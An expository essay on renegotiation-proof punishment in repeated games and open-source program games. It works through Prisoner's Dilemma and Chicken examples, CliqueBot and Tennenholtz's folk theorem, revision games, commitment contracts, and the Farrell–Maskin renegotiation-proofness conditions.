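# Renegotiation-proof punishment between agents that can rewrite their code

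## Punishment, renegotiation and programs that read each other

In game theory, a punishment is renegotiation-proof if the players would not agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. The idea comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and deter cheating by threatening to punish it. It is also relevant to open-source game theory, a newer field in which each player acts through a program that can read the other player's program. Such a program can contain a punishment clause, which determines what it does when the other side has cheated, but code is often easy to rewrite.

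Suppose two players cooperate round after round because each has threatened to defect forever if the other cheats. If one cheats, both face endless mutual defection, and both would gain by abandoning the punishment and cooperating again. But a player who expects this has no punishment to fear, so the threat no longer sustains cooperation.

### Two games and some vocabulary

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, the second player 2's.

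| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of the order of its payoffs. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) set out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a player gets the most by defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Here, mutual cooperation gives both players more, with payoffs of (3, 3) rather than (1, 1).

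Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other. Each can yield or dare.

| Chicken | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a player does best to dare if the other yields and to yield if the other dares. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, one in each player's favour, and mutual yielding is not one of them. This matters for threats, because a player who dares against a darer scores one point less than it would by yielding, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player who defects against a defector is already doing the best it can.

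### How repetition supports a threat, and how talk removes it

When players meet repeatedly, a choice in one round can affect payoffs in later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much future payoffs count. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away is worth δ² times, and so on. A high δ describes patient players, or a game that will probably continue.

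In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the threat is permanent mutual defection. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so the threat easily deters cheating.

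If the players can cancel the punishment after the first offence, both will want to, because renewed cooperation is then worth 30 to each of them and mutual defection only 10. The cheat's total becomes 5 + 27 = 32, which is more than the 30 from cooperating throughout. Greater patience does not deter cheating, because at any value of δ a cheat who is always forgiven gains 2 in the round of the offence and loses nothing later.

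Subgame perfection, the usual test of a credible threat, rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but it does not test whether the players would abandon a threat together. A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Permanent mutual defection passes, since a player who expects the other to defect for ever can do no better than defect too.

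Ray's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) shows the unravelling in a two-round game. In each round, each player chooses A, B or C. They get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and 1 each if both choose C. If one chooses B and the other A, they get 5 and 0 respectively, and any other combination gives both 0. In a single round, it is an equilibrium for both to choose B or for both to choose C, but not for both to choose A. The players can still sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second if both comply and C if either cheats. Without discounting, a player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7 in total, while one who cheats gets 5 + 1 = 6.

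The plan works if the players talk only once, at the start. If they can talk again before the second round, they have every reason to play B whatever happened in the first, since 3 each is better than 1 each. Cheating in the first round then yields 5 + 3 = 8, so the players can no longer sustain A in that round. As Ray observes, the paradox is that the players abandon the best plan through the same collective good sense that led them to it. Renegotiation-proofness refers to a family of formal conditions that exclude such plans, and in general they leave the players with less than the best subgame-perfect equilibrium would.

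### Programs as a source of punishment

Programs offer players a way to make conditional commitments in a game they play only once, where there seems to be no room for punishment. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) explain in *Program equilibrium* that repeated games allow punishment because the players will meet again, while in a single game each player must commit to an action, although each would like its commitment to depend on the other's.

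A program game is built from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, called the base game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other program's text and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as in the base game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one, given the other's. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) stress that this is an equilibrium between the designers, who play a higher-level game of choosing agents. They apply the same idea to human institutions, such as companies, which can read each other's bylaws.

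The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually called CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one owner submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the deviating owner gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither owner can gain by changing programs.

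This argument does not require a second round. The program reads the other program before acting, so it carries out its punishment clause, which begins with "otherwise", in the same move as the offence.

An alternative is a program that simulates its opponent before deciding, but Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that two such programs would simulate each other for ever. His own program, MIRROR, only has to recognise its own text. It consists of a set of instructions followed by a quoted copy of them, and it checks whether the other program has exactly that form. Howard imagines a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 1. Each MIRROR meets four copies of itself and five defectors and scores 13 points, while each defector scores 9.

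Howard credits the idea of players who recognise each other's type to the game theorist Ken Binmore. In a closing note, he adds that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer name Howard and McAfee as forerunners, along with Ariel Rubinstein, who treated games between programs in a 1998 book.

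### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved the general result that a combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. The paper builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

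Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them on average with some choice of strategies in the base game, randomising independently if at all. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The minimax payoff is 1 in both tables above. The other player can hold a player to 1 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and by daring in Chicken, where the best reply to daring is to yield.

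One half of the theorem is easy to see in these two games. No owner gets less than 1 in equilibrium, because it could guarantee itself 1 by submitting a program that always defects or, in Chicken, always yields. To prove the other half, Tennenholtz constructs a program that generalises CliqueBot. It contains the agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategy that holds that deviator to its minimax payoff. If all the players' program texts match, the program plays its part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, it plays the punishment for that player. Since the agreement gives everyone at least the minimax payoff, nobody gains by deviating. In Chicken, the program yields to an exact copy of itself and dares against anything else. This makes mutual yielding an equilibrium of the program game, although it is not one in the base game.

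The conditions don't require the outcome to be fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, they average 1.5 and 4. Both payoffs are above 1, so a pair of programs can enforce this unequal outcome just as well as the equal one.

The result is called a folk theorem after older theorems about repeated games. Van der Hoek and colleagues summarise those theorems as showing that indefinite repetition can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff.

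Both kinds of result depend on how much the punishment hurts the deviator, not on how much it hurts the player who carries it out.

Exact comparison of texts is a fragile basis for cooperation. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to a program makes it fail the test even though it behaves identically, and Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect on each other. Later designs cope better with harmless differences in code. Critch and colleagues analyse a program that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Another design, which Cooper and colleagues extend to more players, cooperates outright with a small probability, so that the chain of simulations ends, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. These programs also defect against opponents that defect,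 so it is still a question whether anyone would want to cancel the punishment.

### Two ways to undo a clause

That question never comes up in Tennenholtz's setting, because the computer runs the programs and determines the payoffs as soon as the owners submit them. No owner has a chance to read the other's program, regret its own clause and change it. Many real owners would have that chance, and they could use it in two ways.

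In a unilateral rewrite, an owner changes its own program without the other side's consent. In a joint renegotiation, both sides accept a change of plan because both prefer it to what would otherwise follow. The two tables give different results when one owner has submitted a conditional program and discovers that the other's program is unconditionally hostile. In the payoffs below, the owner of the conditional program comes first.

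| The other program | Owner keeps the clause | Owner drops it alone | Both change to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Always dares (Chicken) | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner would not drop the punishment clause alone, because it would lose a point by doing so. The two owners would drop the punishment together, because that would raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each. They would do this by both submitting CliqueBot, which restores the clause they had just declined to enforce. They would not submit programs that always cooperate, because each owner could then gain by defecting.

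In Chicken the clause fails sooner, because its owner gains a point by yielding whether or not the other side agrees to anything. An owner of a daring program who expects the other side to yield also has no reason to agree to a payoff of 3, since they expect to get 4 without an agreement. The first question is therefore whether either owner would yield unilaterally, because the answer determines "what would otherwise follow" if the two sides reach no agreement.

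Judging and drafting a punishment clause then comes down to these steps:

1. Find out who can rewrite each program, and until when. An owner may be able to freeze its program, which makes later rewriting impossible, or there may be a resubmission, a further chance to submit programs after both sides have read the first ones.
2. Work out whether the owner would drop the punishment alone.
3. If not, work out whether both sides would drop it together. The theory of repeated games supplies the tests, which need some adaptation before they fit programs.
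4. Where the clause fails, redraft it so that the injured side gains from carrying it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a deviator might have to cooperate for a time while the injured side defects and collects 5, more than the 3 it would get from forgiving at once.
5. Consider programs that renegotiate by design. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines programs of this kind, which fall back on a default when they fail to renegotiate to the same outcome.
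6. Decide when to stop rewriting. An early freeze protects a threat, but it can also set off a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself first and both may end up bound to incompatible demands.
7. Compare the predictions with the behaviour of people and language models in experiments.

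## Stating who can rewrite the code, and whether an owner would drop the punishment alone

A punishment clause deters cheating only if it will still be in the program when the program runs. Where owners have time to rewrite, as they do not in Tennenholtz's model, someone who drafts a clause has to begin with the rules for rewriting:

1. Who can rewrite each program? Usually its owner can, but the owner may have frozen it, or may need the consent of someone else, such as a company that hosts the code.
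2. Until when, and at what cost? The last chance may come at a fixed deadline or at a random moment, and late changes may cost more than early ones.
3. Does the other side see a rewrite, and does it see it in time to respond?
4. Which version of the other program does the clause read? It may read the text that will actually run, or a copy that the other owner filed earlier.

### Reading the text that runs

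Suppose both owners have submitted CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and player 2 then replaces its program with one that always defects, too late for player 1 to respond. In Chicken, suppose both have submitted the program that yields to an exact copy of itself and dares against anything else, and player 2 then replaces its program with one that always dares. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Player 1's clause reads | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
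|---|---|---|
| the text that runs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| an earlier copy | 0, 5 | 1, 4 |

Each player would have received 3 in either game without the late rewrite. Player 2 loses by rewriting, however late, if the clause reads the text that runs, but gains if the clause reads an earlier copy, because player 1's program still finds a match and cooperates or yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 has the same opportunity, so both owners would replace their programs at the last moment and get 1 each.

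A clause should therefore read the other side's final code when the programs run. Player 1 then does not have to notice the rewrite, because its program responds in the same move. This works only if the computer fixes both programs' code before either starts, and shows each program the code that the other will actually run.

Reading the final code does not stop player 1 from rewriting its own program. If player 1 learns in time that it faces a darer, it may want to remove the punishment clause on its own.

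### Rewriting before a deadline

*Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies players who prepare actions and then get chances to revise them at random moments until a deadline. Each player sees what the other has prepared, and only the final actions count. This resembles a program game in which every program is unconditional, so an owner can respond to the other side only by submitting a new program.

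An early version of this work, in Kamada's *Essays in Revision Games* (2012), starts with a case that has no deadline. Two samurai have to defend a village that bandits will attack only once. Each night the attack comes with probability p, and each samurai sees whether the other has come to the gate or hidden. Only their choices on the night of the attack affect their payoffs. Each gets 2 if both defend and 0 if both hide. If only one defends, he gets −1 and the other gets 3.

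Although the bandits attack only once, this is mathematically a repeated game. A samurai's choice tomorrow matters only if the bandits don't come tonight, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − p). If each samurai threatens to hide on every later night once the other has hidden, both will defend as long as δ(1 − p) is at least one third. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the threshold is one half. Owners who do not discount the future could then sustain cooperation even with unconditional programs, if the chance of the programs running before the next opportunity to rewrite is never above one half.

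A fixed deadline prevents this cooperation. Kamada shows that if each player has finitely many actions and one of them is strictly dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to prepare the dominant action throughout. Just before the deadline, the other player will probably have no further chance to revise, so the expected loss from punishment is smaller than the gain from defecting, and both defect. Shortly before that, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the start.

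Cooperation can survive a deadline if players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce, because they can then cooperate a little less at each revision as the deadline approaches. This requires the gain from cheating to shrink faster than the value of cooperating. In one of Kamada's examples, two competing firms adjust their planned output in this way and expect to earn more than 96% of what they would by colluding fully. But the result depends on immediate responses. Where there is a dominant action, any fixed delay before a player can react, however short, brings back defection from the start.

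The argument from the deadline fails when each program reads the other's final code. A program that always defects is not dominant in that case, since it earns 1 against CliqueBot while a copy of CliqueBot earns 3, and two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium. If each program's clause instead reads an earlier copy of the other's code, nothing can respond to the last rewrite and the argument holds.

Chicken has no dominant action, so a deadline has a different effect. In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) let two players revise their actions at separate random times. Each player has two actions, and the game has two equilibria that the players rank differently, as in Chicken. Except in borderline cases, only one outcome is possible. It is one of the two equilibria, and which one depends on the payoffs and on how often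 each player gets to revise. With unconditional programs, one player would then yield and the other would dare, so they could not reach mutual yielding.

### When rewriting costs something

Real owners may also face a cost for changing plans, and that cost may rise over time. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) use rising costs to work out which side can commit itself, whereas earlier models assumed that one side moved first. Their players announce in advance what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more as the deadline approaches, until no change is worth making.

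In their example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and an established firm decides whether to fight the newcomer. The established firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Established firm does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The deadline is at time 20, and a change at time t costs t. Suppose the established firm has announced that it will fight and the newcomer has announced that it will enter. Before the cost of the change, the established firm would gain 3 by backing down, and the newcomer would gain 10 by withdrawing. From time 3 onwards, the established firm can't gain by backing down, but the newcomer can still gain by withdrawing until time 10, so the newcomer gives way.

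Suppose the established firm has announced that it will not fight, and the newcomer enters anyway. Until time 5, the established firm would switch to fighting, because the newcomer would then withdraw and raise the established firm's payoff from 5 to 10, a gain larger than the cost of switching. The newcomer foresees this and stays out from the beginning. The established firm therefore never fights, neither firm pays to switch, and the established firm gets 12 while the newcomer gets 0.

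Caruana and Einav explain that when both sides in such a standoff face the same costs, the side with less to gain from backing down wins. They also prove that in almost all two-player, two-action games, the order of moves doesn't matter if both players can revise often enough. The exceptions include perfectly symmetric games in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. In those games, timing can decide the outcome. The Chicken table above has this symmetry because each player gains exactly 1 by yielding to a player who dares.

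Different rewriting costs break the tie. Suppose both programs are unconditional and player 1's rewriting cost is always twice player 2's. As the costs rise, player 1's exceeds the gain of 1 first, so player 2 has to yield. Player 1 gets 4, so an owner can benefit from a higher rewriting cost.

### The one-sided test

The one-sided test is whether an owner who can still rewrite its program would remove the punishment clause without any agreement. The test is simplest when the other side's program is frozen. The owner compares what it would get by leaving its program alone with what it would get from each program it could submit instead, and keeps the clause if no alternative would give it more.

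In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner would lose a point by dropping the punishment clause against a defector, so it keeps the clause even if it could freely rewrite the code until the last moment.

In Chicken, the owner would gain a point by yielding to a frozen darer, so it rewrites its code to yield, and the darer gets 4 instead of the 3 it would have received for complying. A player who expects this therefore has a reason to submit a darer and freeze it.

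The threat in Chicken can still work if the act of rewriting would subtract more than 1 from the owner's payoff, because the owner then keeps the clause. It can also work if rewriting subtracts nothing but the owner gets the chance only with probability q. The darer then expects 4q, because it gets 4 if the owner rewrites and 0 if the clause runs. Complying gives it 3, so the threat deters a player who cares only about its expected payoff as long as q is no more than three quarters. The clause in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds for any q.

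The owner has to compare whole programs, because a frozen program may itself be conditional. For example, a frozen CliqueBot with a few extra spaces in its text defects against the ordinary CliqueBot, and both owners get 1. If the owner of the ordinary version switched to a program that always cooperates, it would get 0, since the texts would still differ. If it copied the frozen program's text exactly, including the spaces, both programs would cooperate and each owner would get 3. The owner would make this change alone, and its new program would still have a punishment clause.

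If neither program is frozen, there is no fixed opponent to test against. When both programs dare, each owner would gain by yielding but would rather wait for the other to yield. How hard rewriting is and when each owner can do it then determine who yields, which gives each side a reason to freeze its program first.

### Contracts that make a threat expensive to drop

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A player can try to make a threat credible by signing a contract with a third party, such as a bank or a manager, under which the player loses money by backing down. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. However, the two signatories may cancel the contract when the threat fails.

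Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, argue that a contract between a player and a third party has no strategic effect if it is complete, meaning its payments can depend on everything that happens in the game, and the parties can renegotiate it without friction. To change the outcome, the contract must commit the player to something it would otherwise not want to do, at a point the game is not supposed to reach. If the game reaches that point, the player and the third party have more to share if the player acts in its own interest, so they write a new contract. Everyone can foresee this, so only the subgame-perfect outcomes of the original game remain.

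In their first example, a small bargaining game, player 1 makes a low or high offer and player 2 then accepts or refuses it. The payoffs, listed with player 1's first, come from an earlier version of the work, Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (2008).

| | Player 2 refuses | Player 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 makes the low offer | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
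| Player 1 makes the high offer | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 2 would like to threaten to refuse the low offer, because player 1 would then make the high one. The threat is not credible, since player 2 gets 1 by accepting the low offer and nothing by refusing it. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts it.

Suppose player 2 can sign a contract with a third party who sees whether player 2 accepts, but not which offer player 1 made. For simplicity, assume the third party will sign any contract that costs it nothing on average. Under this contract, player 2 receives 1 from the third party for refusing and nothing for accepting. Player 2 accepts the high offer, because 2 is more than 1. After the low offer, player 2 gets 1 either way and is willing to refuse, so player 1 makes the high offer.

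Suppose player 1 makes the low offer anyway. If player 2 refuses it, the third party has to pay 1. Player 2 and the third party could both do better with a new contract in which the third party pays 0.5 if player 2 accepts and nothing if player 2 refuses. Player 2 would then accept the offer and get 1.5 in total, and the third party would lose 0.5 instead of 1. A third party who could see the low offer would agree to this.

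A third party who cannot see the offer has a reason to refuse the new contract. It expected player 1 to make the high offer and player 2 to accept it, which would cost the third party nothing, so the new contract looks like a request for 0.5 in return for nothing. Player 2 would make the same claim after either offer and cannot prove which one it received. The third party therefore refuses, and the old contract and its threat stay in place.

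This equilibrium depends on what the third party believes when it unexpectedly receives a proposal. Gerratana and Koçkesen check that the outcome survives a stricter test, which rules out beliefs that do not fit player 2's incentives for making the proposal. The result also does not depend on player 2 being indifferent. In the 2008 version, an agent bargains for player 2, who cannot see the offer. The agent has to hand over 2 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. Accepting the low offer would leave the agent with a loss of 1, so it strictly prefers to refuse and lose 0.5. Player 2 turns down the agent's proposals for a new contract.

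Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example looks much like the first but has the opposite result. It is a sequential version of the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 sees that choice before making their own.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses left | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
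| Player 1 chooses right | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without a contract, player 2 copies player 1's choice, so player 1 chooses left. Player 2 would rather commit to choosing right whatever player 1 does, because player 1 would then choose right too. Suppose a contract supports this threat, and the third party again sees only player 2's choice. If player 1 still chooses left, player 2 can offer the third party 0.5 more than it now expects, whichever option player 2 chooses. Player 2 then chooses left, gains 1 and pays 0.5 of it to the third party.

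The third party accepts without knowing what player 1 did. Under the old contract, player 2 would choose right whatever player 1 had done, so the third party expected the same payment in every case and can be sure the new offer is better. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the third party had a reason to refuse, because its position depended on an offer it could not see.

Gerratana and Koçkesen also review other obstacles to renegotiation. In Mathias Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm signs a contract with a labour union to keep a competitor out. By the time the union can propose a new contract, the firm has learned something about its own payoffs that the union does not know, so the original contract can still deter entry. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) consider contracts that the parties announce publicly and may then renegotiate in secret, before the agent receives private information.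 Whether the announcement works as a commitment depends on how each side's actions affect the other's payoffs and best responses. In Bensaid and Gary-Bobo's 1993 model, the parties see everything but cannot freely transfer utility to each other. In some games this preserves the commitment, since one party may have no way to compensate the other for a change.

Private information may protect only part of a threat from renegotiation. In an entry game from Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, the established firm is one of two types, and the third party does not know which. A contract that makes both types fight a newcomer does not survive renegotiation. The contract has to let the type that gains more from tolerating the newcomer do so.

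### A program cannot refuse to change

None of these contract models concerns code, so applying them to programs is an inference. Changing a contract takes two parties, and every obstacle described above either gives one of them a reason to refuse or makes it hard for them to agree on terms. A program has no interests and cannot refuse its owner's rewrite. An owner with sole control of its program therefore faces fewer obstacles than the parties to even the simplest contract, and it keeps the whole gain. If the owner can rewrite freely after seeing a frozen darer in Chicken, nothing stops it from removing the punishment clause.

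The owner could make rewriting somewhat harder by giving a third party, such as the company that hosts the program, a veto over rewrites. A veto alone would achieve little, because a host that receives the same fee whatever happens would consent for a small bonus, just as the third party does in the battle of the sexes. The owner gains 1 by yielding to a darer and could offer the host half of that.

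The bargaining example suggests a better arrangement, in which the host cannot see the other side's program and agrees to pay the owner 1 if the owner's program dares and nothing if it yields. Against a darer, the owner would then get 1 by leaving the clause in place, the same as it would get by yielding without the payment. It would gain from a rewrite only if the host contributed. A host that believed the other side had complied would refuse, because it would already expect to pay nothing.

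When programs read each other, however, the host can infer from the owner's request for a rewrite that the other side did not comply. If the other side had complied by submitting an exact copy of the owner's program, the owner would have no reason to ask, because changing its own program would break the match and make the other program dare. Only an owner facing a program that does not match would ask, and a host that worked this out would agree to the change. To rely on the host's ignorance, the owner would need a clause that tolerates some changes to its own program, so that it might also want a rewrite when the other side had complied. Otherwise it needs a host that will not negotiate at all, which is in practice a freeze.

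## Testing whether both sides would cancel a punishment in repeated play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner does not need a contract or a freeze to keep its punishment clause against a defector, because dropping the clause alone would lower its payoff by one point. The two owners might still agree to drop it together. In the 1980s, economists developed tests for whether players would make such an agreement when they play repeatedly and can talk between rounds.

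The threat of permanent mutual defection deters cheating when δ is at least one half, and neither player would abandon it alone. Stating payoffs as averages per round, by multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ, makes it easier to see whether they would abandon it together.

After an offence, both players expect an average payoff of 1, but restarting their original strategies would give them 3 each. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that it is inconsistent to expect them to keep defecting. If the players believe they can sustain cooperation, one act of cheating gives them no reason to stop believing it.

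### A weak test and a strong one

A continuation of an equilibrium is the play its strategies prescribe after a particular history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for every player than another. An equilibrium that threatens permanent mutual defection fails this condition because it contains one continuation worth (3, 3) and another worth (1, 1). Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

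Farrell and Maskin present the condition as a compromise about how much the past can matter. If past actions had no influence on later play, no threat would work. Subgame perfection lets the past commit the players to a plan they both dislike. Under the weak condition, the past can determine which of several plans they follow, but it cannot hold them to one when another in the same equilibrium is better for both.

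The weak condition compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other, so some poor equilibria pass. For example, if both players defect in every round whatever has happened, every continuation is the same, so none is better than another. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations is strictly worse for everyone than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Unconditional defection fails this test if the players are patient enough to have a weakly renegotiation-proof way of cooperating.

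Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that the strong condition lets players reject a plan in favour of any weakly renegotiation-proof alternative, even one they would later abandon. In some games no equilibrium satisfies the condition. Bernheim and Ray avoid this problem by considering chains of objections. Players tempted to leave one set of plans for another may notice that further objections would lead them back to the first set, so they would have little reason to leave. Bernheim and Ray call a set consistent if the players can answer every objection to it in this way, and they show that a consistent set always exists.

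### One round of penance

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can pass both tests if the punishment benefits the injured side. One such punishment is a penance, in which the player who cheated cooperates while the injured player defects. The illustrative scheme below uses the Prisoner's Dilemma table and assumes that both players see all past actions and have the same discount factor.

1. Both players cooperate until one of them defects.
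2. In the next round the offender cooperates and the other player defects.
3. Both then go back to cooperating.
4. A player who breaks any of these rules, including an offender who refuses to do penance, owes a round of penance next. If both break them at once, player 2 owes it.

Cheating on a cooperating partner brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the offender gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3δ after discounting. The threat therefore deters cheating if δ is at least two thirds.

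An offender who defects instead of doing penance gets 1 rather than 0, but must then do the penance in the following round, which lowers its payoff in that round by 3. The offender therefore does not gain by refusing if δ is at least one third. The injured player has no reason to be lenient because it gets 5 by defecting, whereas cooperating would give it 3 and oblige it to do penance itself.

From the start of the penance, the offender's average payoff is 3δ and the injured player's is 5 − 2δ. With δ = 0.9, the possible continuations have these values.

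| What the players do from now on | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1 does penance, then both cooperate | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Player 2 does penance, then both cooperate | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The offender would like to skip the penance, but the injured player would lose 0.2 on average by agreeing. No continuation is worse for both players than another, so the equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof. It is also strongly renegotiation-proof because every continuation is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give one player more without giving the other less.

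Less patient players need a longer penance. With δ = 0.6, one round lowers the offender's payoff by only 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2, but two rounds lower it by 1.8 + 1.08 = 2.88. Three rounds would be too many, because the offender would average about 0.65 from the start of the penance and could get 1 by refusing for ever.

### Farrell's mistaken conjecture

Joseph Farrell first proposed renegotiation-proof equilibrium in an unpublished 1983 paper. He conjectured that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the condition would leave only mutual defection in every round, the same outcome as in the one-shot game.

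Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed the opposite. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome with an equilibrium in which the punishing player always profits from the punishment. Renegotiation then removes none of the outcomes that subgame perfection allows. A review of the published version (1989) calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

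Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept van Damme's correction in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*. They add that cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors for which it is subgame-perfect.

With the payoffs used here, that means every δ from one half upwards. A single round of penance needs a δ of at least two thirds, but adding a second, milder round lowers the threshold to one half. Suppose the offender cooperates again in the second round and the injured player cooperates with probability one third, so the offender gets 1 on average instead of 3. The two rounds together reduce the offender's discounted payoff by 3δ + 2δ², which is at least 2 exactly when δ is at least one half.

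This milder round works only if the offender can check the probability with which the injured player chose its action. Farrell and Maskin assume that players can observe each other's randomisation, but remark that this assumption is not strictly necessary. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, respond that counterexamples exist. If players see only the resulting action, each possible action needs its own continuation to keep the randomising player indifferent, and both players may prefer one of these continuations to another.

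### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin's main theorem extends the argument to other two-player games. Suppose the players have agreed on payoffs above their minimax levels. To punish player 1, they need a pair of actions, one for each player, with two properties:

- Player 1 gets less than its agreed payoff even if it makes its best reply to player 2's action in the pair.
- Player 2 gets at least its own agreed payoff when both carry out the pair.

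They need a corresponding pair for punishing player 2. If both pairs exist, the agreed payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof whenever δ is close enough to 1. The conditions are also almost necessary, because every weakly renegotiation-proof agreement has such pairs, except that the offender's best reply may give it exactly its agreed payoff instead of less.

The first property refers to the best reply because an offender can refuse to play its part. If refusing earned it as much as the original agreement, the punishment would not deter it. The second property ensures that the injured player does not want to forgive.

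To turn the pairs into an equilibrium, the players repeat the relevant pair for a number of rounds and then return to the agreement. The punishment has to be long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, but short enough that the offender would rather finish it than start it again. The offender's prospects improve with every round it completes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair has the offender cooperate and the injured player defect. The offender can get at most 1 against a defector, while the injured player gets 5, the highest payoff in the table. The pair therefore supports every feasible agreement that gives both players more than 1, including the unequal one in which they average 1.5 and 4.

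The same method supports mutual yielding in repeated Chicken. After an offence, the offender yields and the injured player dares, so the offender gets 1 and the injured player gets 4. Compared with mutual yielding, the offender gained 1 from the offence and loses 2 in the punishment round, so one round is enough if δ is at least one half. Neither player would deviate unilaterally in that round, since yielding is the best reply to daring and vice versa. The injured player would not agree to cancel the punishment, since it is getting the highest payoff in the game. The one-shot punishment clause in Chicken fails because the injured player has to dare against an opponent who also dares. Repetition adds a later round in which the offender can yield instead.

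Thirty years after the theorem appeared, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in its proof. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), they give a counterexample to one step and a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. In an earlier draft, *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), Günther traces the problem to agreements whose payoffs no single pair of actions can produce, even with randomisation.

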